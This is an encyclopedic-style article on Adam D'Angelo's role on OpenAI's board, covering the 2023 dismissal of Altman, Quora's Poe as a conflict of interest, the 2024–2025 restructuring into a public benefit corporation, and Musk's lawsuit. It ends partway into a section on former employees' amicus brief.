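# Adam D'Angelo's role on the OpenAI board during the 2024–2025 restructuring

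## D'Angelo's place on the board before the restructuring

Adam D'Angelo is an American internet entrepreneur who co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora. He has been a director of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2018. In November 2023, he and three other directors voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, and those three left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was a director throughout the restructuring, which changed the legal form of OpenAI's business. The board proposed the change in December 2024 and completed it on October 28, 2025.

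D'Angelo now sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top of the organisation, and OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. He is also a member of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He has said little in public about how OpenAI should be governed. Most of the record consists of votes and statements by the board as a body, which do not show what any one director argued for.

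### A charity with a business inside it

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its stated charitable purpose, usually called the mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, a machine that reasons at least as well as people at everything they do. A nonprofit corporation can hire staff, pay them well and sell products, but it has no shareholders and may not hand out profits, so it cannot offer investors a return.

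By the autumn of 2017 this had become a serious obstacle. OpenAI depended on Musk's donations, and the founders had concluded that computing power would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, described their discussions in court in May 2026. According to the local news outlet Piedmont Exedra, they considered a for-profit subsidiary, a combination with Musk's car company Tesla and even a cryptocurrency offering, but did none of these at the time. Musk left the board in February 2018. Brockman was a defendant in a dispute with Musk, so his account of who wanted what calls for some caution, though the shortage of money is easier to believe.

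In 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million stake could pay out at most $1 billion. The founders thought AGI might produce more wealth than any company ever had, and the cap reserved the largest part of it for the nonprofit.

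The nonprofit's board also kept control of the subsidiary. Directors of an American corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty. Loyalty in practice means looking after shareholders' financial interests in an ordinary company, but in a charity it means serving the charitable purpose. OpenAI's directors therefore had to put the mission first even when the subsidiary's investors stood to lose money, and those investors had no vote in choosing the directors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business by November 2023 but got little notice that the board was about to dismiss Altman.

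OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to weigh that purpose, shareholders' interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but does not fix how much weight each gets. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. A PBC can sell ordinary shares with no cap on returns, which makes it far easier to finance than the 2019 structure, but its directors have a looser duty to the public purpose unless some further rule binds them.

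A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for betraying it, and OpenAI's intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, cannot practically file a claim. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's duties on the public's behalf, with the power to sue to stop it from diverting its assets to private ends. Delaware has authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California does because OpenAI has its headquarters and much of its property there. The nonprofit's control of the business was among its most valuable assets, so a plan to give up or weaken that control was bound to interest both attorneys general.

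### From Facebook to OpenAI

D'Angelo came to the OpenAI board from consumer internet companies. The software company Asana's director biography, *Adam D’Angelo*, dates his time at Facebook from June 2005 to June 2008. He became Facebook's first chief technology officer in November 2006, and he had run Quora since June 2009. He has a computer science degree from the California Institute of Technology, where he found artificial intelligence so hard to get working that he did not pursue it.

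Semafor's April 2023 interview with D'Angelo, *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo on Poe becoming the web browser for AI*, is the best source for his own view of his position. Quora had used machine learning since 2011 to choose what each reader saw, and he expected that AI would one day write text as well. When OpenAI asked him to join its board in 2018, one attraction was that the seat would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI". This was a candid remark from a charity's director, since following the field was useful to Quora.

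When asked about safety, D'Angelo first said that he was speaking for Quora, not OpenAI. He said the fear that AI might become more intelligent than people was legitimate, and that whatever ends up in control should share human values. He thought the problem could be solved, and described his role on OpenAI's board as helping to steer toward a solution. He rejected claims that doom was certain. He argued that people who foresee a single all-powerful system are mistaken, because everyone else will by then have powerful AI too and can use it to defend themselves or enforce the law. He also did not expect one company to win the market, a forecast that was the premise of the product he was selling.

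By the autumn of 2023, three departures had left OpenAI's board with six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, D'Angelo, and two other directors from outside the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. On November 17, D'Angelo, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. Four votes were the smallest possible majority, so the dismissal would have failed without D'Angelo's. He may also have helped to assemble the case against Altman. In October 2025 Sutskever testified, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors, and that the request came from "most likely Adam D'Angelo". His memory was hazy. He recalled D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots, then said that either D'Angelo or all three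 independent directors had asked for them. After the dismissal, Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, discussed Altman's return with D'Angelo, and 745 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The settlement announced on November 21 brought Altman back under a new board of three: D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to go. However, he and Brockman did not regain their own seats at that point, and keeping D'Angelo looks like part of the same compromise, preserving a link with the old board in return for the departure of its other members. This is an inference from the terms of the deal, since D'Angelo has not explained why he was the one who stayed.

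### Quora, Poe and the conflict of interest

Meanwhile, D'Angelo's company, Quora, had entered OpenAI's line of business. He told Semafor that early in 2022 Quora decided AI-written text had become good enough to matter. The company first tried using AI to answer questions on Quora and found the answers about as good as an average person's but well short of an expert's. AI was fast, though, which suited chat. Quora began building a separate chat app that August and was still working on it when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

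The app is called Poe, short for "Platform for Open Exploration". Accounts differ on whether it launched in December 2022 or February 2023 because it opened in two stages. The technology blogger John Gruber (2022) quoted D'Angelo's announcement of an invitation-only test on December 21, 2022. The app opened to everyone on February 3, 2023, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Gruber (2023). At that point it ran only on iOS.

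Poe offers chatbots from different companies. At its public launch it used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and afaqs!'s *Quora launches its AI chatbot Poe* quotes D'Angelo as expecting many more to follow. He compared Poe to a web browser or a game console, a single place where people could use whatever the AI companies made. He said, "Customers pay us and then we pay the AI labs."

Quora was both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. As a customer, it wanted cheap, dependable access to OpenAI's models. It also sold a chat subscription that competed with ChatGPT for users and offered a rival's models alongside OpenAI's. D'Angelo anticipated this competition, telling Semafor that most AI companies lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product but that OpenAI would eventually acquire it. A director of OpenAI may vote on its prices, product plans and partnerships, and will at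 least hear about them. The best decision for OpenAI could be bad for Quora, and D'Angelo owed loyalty to both companies.

The overlap became hard to ignore on November 6, 2023, eleven days before the vote to dismiss Altman, when he announced versions of ChatGPT that users could customise for particular tasks. In April, D'Angelo had described a similar future for Poe, as the common interface for language tutors and other specialised bots, with a way for outside developers to add their own models. The timing raises the suspicion that D'Angelo voted with Quora in mind.

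There is little evidence that Poe, Quora's chat app, influenced D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The summary does not mention Quora or Poe, so it does not clear D'Angelo by name. But the breakdown of trust could explain the dismissal without Poe, and three directors who were not running a rival chat app voted the same way he did.

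In a post on the night of his formal return, Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo after people raised questions about Quora and Poe. He wrote that D'Angelo had always been very clear with him and the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the others ever thought it necessary. Altman added that Quora was a large customer and that the board had found it helpful to have a customer's voice. He said OpenAI would have many such entanglements as it grew, and that it would disclose them fully and let the board decide how to handle each one.

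This testimony is useful because it comes from the man D'Angelo had just voted to fire. But he gave it eight days after a settlement that both men needed to last, and he named no decision from which D'Angelo had stepped aside. Recusal means that a director stays out of the discussion and the vote when a matter touches their other interests. It works well for something like a contract between OpenAI and Quora, but much less well for deciding what ChatGPT should become, because almost any answer affects Poe and a director cannot forget what they have read in the board papers.

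Brockman seems to have wanted more than Altman's post implied was needed. According to WIRED, he testified in May 2026 that he had supported D'Angelo's removal from the board or partial recusal. The two accounts are compatible, since Altman could have been satisfied with D'Angelo's disclosures while Brockman wanted further action. But Brockman was not a neutral judge of D'Angelo. The majority that dismissed Altman had removed Brockman from the board on the same day, and by the time of the trial his OpenAI stock was worth about $30 billion.

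The board tightened its rules after the crisis. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo were joining the board and that Altman was returning to it. OpenAI also listed governance changes, including a stronger conflict of interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees. The announcement has only one line on the conflict of interest policy, with no explanation of what had changed or how the new rules would apply to a director whose company sells a competing product. D'Angelo is mentioned only as one of the current directors with whom the new members would work.

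Quora's stake in the chatbot market was growing during these months. In January 2024, David George (2024) announced in *Investing in Quora and Poe* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was investing in the company. He argued that ordinary consumers had seen little of AI beyond ChatGPT and found the growing number of models daunting. Quora's new backers were betting on a consumer need that ChatGPT had not met and that OpenAI had good reason to want to meet itself.

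### Executive chair of Quora

In November 2026 D'Angelo became executive chair of Quora's board, and John Peacock succeeded him as chief executive. This somewhat reduces D'Angelo's conflict of interest, because Peacock now decides Poe's prices, its features and the terms on which it buys from OpenAI. Knowledge from OpenAI's boardroom would be most useful in those decisions.

Much of the conflict of interest remains. As chair, D'Angelo still owes Quora a director's loyalty, and an executive chair, unlike a non-executive one, ordinarily takes part in management. He also invested $20 million of his own money in Quora's $50 million funding round in 2012. If OpenAI's board considers a contract with Quora or a product aimed at Poe's users, he has the same reason to recuse himself as before.

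## The board's plans and statements, December 2024 to October 2025

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, and Altman spoke for the board throughout the restructuring. Taylor issued its main statements, and Altman explained the plans to employees and reporters. D'Angelo did not publicly present or defend any of the plans.

### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI had been discussing since September 2024 how to split the business from the charity. On December 19, in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024), Taylor said he believed that reaching AGI would keep requiring billions of dollars, which would be increasingly hard to raise under the 2019 structure. But if the nonprofit gave up control of the business, the board had to make sure the nonprofit got a fair price. Taylor agreed that this was somewhat like an ordinary board selling part or all of a company.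 The nonprofit might receive a large upfront payment, a stake in the business, or both.

Eight days later, OpenAI (2024) published the plan in a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The capped-profit subsidiary would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science; the post did not list AI safety among them. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, published by a coalition that campaigned against the plan, describes the proposal as an ordinary PBC and an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

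The main reason OpenAI gave was that it needed more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote in the post that investors at that scale "need conventional equity". It also complained that under the existing structure the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. The first limit was deliberate, because the 2019 design bound the directors to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The second complaint understated the nonprofit's position, since control of a leading AI developer probably gave it more influence over how AGI turned out than any grant programme could.

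### Deadlines and a price

OpenAI had already promised investors that it would restructure. The funding round of autumn 2024 required the change within two years, and a later round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required it by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Because OpenAI had accepted these terms, it was partly responsible for the pressure to restructure, and a long delay by the directors or the attorneys general could cost it billions of dollars.

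Reports differ on how much SoftBank could hold back. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), says $10 billion of a $30 billion investment. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* says $20 billion was at risk. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) mentions a $22.5 billion payment that SoftBank reportedly approved in October 2025 on condition that the restructuring went through. These figures may cover different parts of the same deal. The lowest, $10 billion, equals OpenAI's 2019 estimate of the total cost of building AGI.

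The board also had to decide what the nonprofit would get. In January 2025, The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025) reported talks to value the charitable arm at $30 billion, about 19% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI the previous October. SoftBank was soon reported to be negotiating at a valuation of up to $340 billion, of which $30 billion would be only about 9%. A fixed dollar amount was a poor bargain for the nonprofit while the valuation was rising this fast.

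Altman's position made the negotiation more awkward. The Decoder's *OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control could cost billions of dollars* pointed out that he was on both sides of it, as chief executive of the business and a director of the charity.

By February the board was considering a different arrangement, which would give the nonprofit special voting rights in the new company. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) presented this as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. It would also have answered some of the criticism that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose. The final structure relies on special voting rights.

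### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, the board withdrew the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Taylor said the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business and would also become a large shareholder in it. He said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and after "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman gave the same reason in a letter to employees. Neither explained which arguments had changed the directors' minds. The board may have been persuaded, or it may have concluded that the December version would be blocked, since the two attorneys general could go to court to stop it.

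The new plan kept much of the December plan. OpenAI would still turn the business into a PBC with ordinary shares and remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available and might eventually need trillions. On a call with reporters, Taylor declined to give the size of the nonprofit's stake, according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. He said the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors, who would probably be the same as its own at first. Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company" but thought the new plan was more than adequate.

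SoftBank seems to have agreed. Lovely reported that its finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective. Investors may never have needed the nonprofit to give up control, only ordinary shares with no cap, in which case the December plan gave away more than it had to. Or they may have judged the new form of control too weak to worry about. Lovely leans toward the second explanation, because the power to dismiss directors does not change their legal duty to weigh shareholders' interests while they serve.

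### The letter to California's attorney general

OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dated May 15, which Lovely obtained and published. They wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure. Lovely thought this contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but the two claims can both be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors stay away. A stronger reason to doubt the lawyers' claim is that OpenAI was asking Bonta not to block the plan, which gave it a strong incentive to stress how much money the old structure was costing it.

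The letter was more specific than the May 5 announcement about the nonprofit's powers and assets. The nonprofit would be able to dismiss the new company's directors, would exchange its existing economic interests for a "substantial equity stake", and would have access to the company's technology and staff. Lovely inferred from the word "access" that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would hold something more like a licence. The lawyers also conceded that a PBC's directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, whereas the old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission first.

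The lawyers told Bonta that the plan came from "careful consideration by the Board of the Nonprofit". They misspelled two directors' names in the same letter, though this is weak evidence of how carefully the board had deliberated. They also claimed that the board was stronger than ever. A former employee told Lovely that this was false and that most of the directors were Altman loyalists. D'Angelo does not fit that description well, because he was the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman. However, his vote in 2023 does not show how independent he was in 2025.

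### Completion and the end of capped profit

Microsoft still had to agree, and after months of talks the two companies reached a non-binding memorandum of understanding in September. On September 11, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. That was about 20% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in a planned share sale, and an unnamed source described it as a minimum, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI restructure to give nonprofit over $100 billion stake*. Taylor also promised that the new company's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

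The restructuring closed on October 28. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the newly renamed OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26%, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

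In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps. Altman had argued in his May letter that capped profit made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This argument is reasonable if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, because investors would then never reach their caps and the nonprofit's old claim would pay little or nothing, whereas 26% of an ordinary company is worth a great deal. But the founders had designed the caps for the case in which AGI produces extraordinary wealth. In that case, about three-quarters of any further gain now goes to other shareholders, before counting any extra shares the Foundation receives through its warrant.

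The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the nonprofit had sold this claim for far too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises his argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he wrote that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in OpenAI, and that the company was worth well over $500 billion once those interests were counted. Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, also testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit had given up significant value, according to Piedmont Exedra.

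The nonprofit also lost its exclusive claim to AGI, which is harder to price. Lovely notes that OpenAI had been committed to AGI belonging only to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity. Under the old agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Transformer explains that Microsoft's access now lasts through 2032 and covers any AGI built by then.

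OpenAI argues that the deal gives the nonprofit money it can use before AGI arrives, and that the nonprofit's wealth will grow with the company's. The nonprofit entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued at an OpenAI Forum event that the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI, access to computing power. OpenAI also points out that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers. The attorneys general hired their own advisers to check that the price was fair, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The advisers' involvement is the best evidence against the charge that the nonprofit was simply cheated. It is less decisive on Mowshowitz's point, because the value of the nonprofit's old claim depended mostly on the chance of enormous profits decades from now, which financial advisers cannot reliably estimate.

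### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire shares in the future. The Foundation will get shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares it will get. A tenfold rise, equivalent to about 17% a year, would take the company's value from $500 billion to roughly $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues many new shares in the meantime, because the test applies to the price per share. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. But when Transformer examined the deal, OpenAI had not said how many shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders could not check this claim.

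The Foundation can halt the release of an unsafe model, but a halt could lower the share price on which its own wealth depends. The warrant's terms partly address the possible objection that it rewards speed. OpenAI describes a test of the share price only when the warrant expires in 2040, so the Foundation does as well if the company grows slowly and reaches the target that year as if it gets there in 2030 and stays there. The warrant does reward size, but so did capped profit. The 26% stake probably matters more to the directors' incentives, since it loses value whenever the share price falls.

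### The stake in late 2026

The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring valued its holdings at about $167 billion on December 31, 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The holdings consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. They made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Almost all of this wealth is on paper, and the nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025.

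The stake is probably worth much more now. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a new funding round in November 2026, and a 26% stake at that valuation would be worth $325 billion. This is an upper estimate because new shares reduce every existing holder's percentage, and each percentage point the Foundation has lost since October 2025 would lower the total by $12.5 billion. The valuation is also not final. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls $1.25 trillion a target for a round still incomplete on December 1, and reports that OpenAI had originally sought at least $1.4 trillion but found too little interest.

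### D'Angelo and the board's vote

D'Angelo has made no known public statement about the restructuring, whether in a post, an interview or court testimony. He did not immediately respond when WIRED asked him in May 2026 about Brockman's testimony on his conflict of interest (*'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*).

The closest thing to a record of D'Angelo's position is OpenAI's description of its structure, which says the board approved the terms unanimously and lists him among the independent directors. He therefore presumably voted for the final deal, unless he recused himself. His vote would not show what he thought of the December plan or whether he had any part in reversing it, because a director could have voted yes in October whether he had fought to keep the nonprofit in control or would have preferred to end that control.

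It is also unclear who negotiated for the nonprofit. Boards often appoint a committee of independent directors to negotiate separately when a chief executive has interests on both sides of a deal. OpenAI's statements mention outside legal and financial advisers but no such committee, and no known public account names members of one. As a long-serving independent director, D'Angelo would have been an obvious candidate, but there is no evidence that he took that role.

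## The challenges from Elon Musk and former employees

Elon Musk and a group of former OpenAI employees separately tried to stop the board from ending the nonprofit's control of the business. Musk sued as a donor, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to him. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The former employees based their case on the charity's duty to the public and took it mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

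### Musk's lawsuit before the trial

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco state court on February 29, 2024, ten months before the board published its restructuring plan. He accused them of breaking a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity's benefit instead of for profit. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI called the suit "incoherent" and "frivolous", and that Altman feared it was a ruse to get at OpenAI's technology. Musk dropped the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

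Musk sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of fraud and racketeering. In November, his *First Amended Complaint* (2024) expanded the case to 26 claims, including a new claim that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI broke antitrust law. It added Microsoft as a defendant, and Musk's AI company, xAI, and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs.

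Later that month Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to block the conversion until the case was over. He had to show a good chance of winning and a risk of harm that the court could not repair afterwards. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. She said she did not grant injunctions "unless I know what the endgame is", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

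The judge refused Musk's request for an injunction on March 4. She considered it a toss-up whether his exchanges with the other founders had created a binding commitment, which was not enough for an injunction. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest in the question. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said he would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The ruling left the board free to go ahead, and OpenAI completed the restructuring six months before the trial began. By then Musk had to ask the court to undo a finished transaction, which is usually harder than stopping a planned one.

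The judge narrowed the case over the next few months. In April she put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely and set a trial for March 2026 (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). On May 1 she threw out several claims, including false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty, but kept others, including unjust enrichment and fraud. *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Daily Journal, 2025) treated the fraud claim as the most important of those that remained. In August she dismissed the racketeering claims because Musk's rewritten version still lacked detail about how the alleged scheme had worked (MLex, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case*).

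OpenAI (2025) had countersued on April 9. According to The American Bazaar, it accused Musk of using lawsuits, social media and press statements to damage OpenAI and help xAI. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead in August, but the jury that heard Musk's claims in 2026 did not decide the counterclaims.

The most important claim left was breach of charitable trust. If someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient can become legally bound to use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money came without conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public (2026). In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear and sent the claim to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to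 Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

### The trial and verdict

Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked the court to unwind the restructuring, restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). He also wanted the defendants to give up to $134 billion, and asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. He then dropped his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly from that breach).

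Jury selection began on April 27, 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into liability and remedies phases, and the jury would only advise her, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, compared the restructuring to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, Daily Journal reported. Altman denied stealing a charity. He testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

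On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which in a case like this depends on when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. The limits for Musk's two claims were two and three years (The Ringer, 2026). *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal case. He was therefore late under either limit.

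The jurors' finding is easy to believe. In 2019 OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in September 2020 Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as her own and dismissed the claims that day. Gold and Delouya reported for CNN that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

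### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. They also did not decide on Microsoft's role or on the defence that Musk's own misconduct should bar his claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that it is still unsettled whether donors to a nonprofit AI developer can challenge its conversion at all. The hearing on remedies had already begun when the verdict came in, and Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reported that the hearing ended at that point.

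The verdict therefore does not indicate whether the restructuring was lawful. The board published its plan in December 2024, so nobody could have known about it in 2021. Musk seems to have lost on the time limit because he presented the restructuring as the latest stage of a betrayal that had begun years earlier, and he had known about the earlier stages. His deadline would not bind an attorney general. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, although Bonta declined to join Musk's case in April 2025.

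Musk dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He was right that the jurors had not judged the substance of his case. But time limits also protect people who rely on an unchallenged arrangement, and OpenAI had raised billions of dollars while Musk waited. His appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the date the time limit expired was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

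It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. In July 2026 he won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, though they doubted the claims would get far. After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers had said that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (quoted in Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). The unresolved antitrust claims could also delay an appeal, because the losing side in federal court normally has to wait until the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them.

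### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, while his request for an injunction was pending, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. Altman refused on X the same day and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. But the decision belonged to the board, and on February 14 Taylor announced that the directors had unanimously rejected the bid. D'Angelo, who was one of those directors, has not publicly explained his vote.

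Taylor said that OpenAI was not for sale and that the bid was Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition. He added that any reorganisation would strengthen the nonprofit and its mission. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told Musk's side that the offer was not in the mission's best interests.

This was the right standard for a charity's board to apply. When the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control of it, they normally have to get shareholders the best price. A charity's directors can turn down any price if keeping the asset better serves the charity's purpose. If they part with the asset, they have to get fair value, and a serious outside offer is evidence of what that value is.

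The rejection is easy to defend, because Musk owned xAI and a sale would have put OpenAI's technology under a competitor's control. The bid was also hard to reconcile with his lawsuit, in which he argued that nobody could turn the charity's assets to private profit. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he seemed to exempt himself from that rule. Musk answered in a court filing that he would withdraw the offer if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped trying to sell its assets.

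The price was harder for the board to ignore, because the board still planned to exchange the nonprofit's control for shares in the new company. Toberoff argued that if OpenAI's leaders wanted to take control from the charity, they had to compensate it fairly. On this view, Musk's offer set a minimum value for the nonprofit's stake. The offer was more than three times the $30 billion reportedly under discussion for the charitable arm in January. It equalled 62% of OpenAI's latest valuation, but only about 29% of the valuation SoftBank was reportedly negotiating.

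The floor argument is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Musk was bidding for control, and buyers pay extra for that. He also had a reason to bid high whether or not he wanted to complete the purchase, because raising the amount the nonprofit had to receive would leave less for OpenAI's other investors.

OpenAI called the offer a sham in its countersuit, and the dispute resurfaced at the trial. On April 30, 2026, Musk's lawyers opened the door to potentially damaging evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document. Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial to look into it (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*). According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she later scolded Toberoff for testimony about the bid that she considered a waste of time. The jurors never had to decide whether the offer was genuine.

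The nonprofit eventually received a stake worth well over what Musk had offered. The stake was a slightly smaller share of the company than his bid had represented at SoftBank's reported valuation, but the nonprofit also kept the power to choose the company's directors.

Taylor's statement that OpenAI was not for sale was hard to reconcile with the December plan, which he had agreed was somewhat like selling a company. The two positions were consistent if the directors cared about who would control OpenAI as well as how much the nonprofit was paid. But that would mean money could not fully replace the value of control to the mission, as the former employees would soon argue.

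### The former employees' case

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's case. An amicus brief lets people outside a lawsuit give the court information or arguments. The former employees' argument did not depend on what anyone had promised Musk or how much he had donated.

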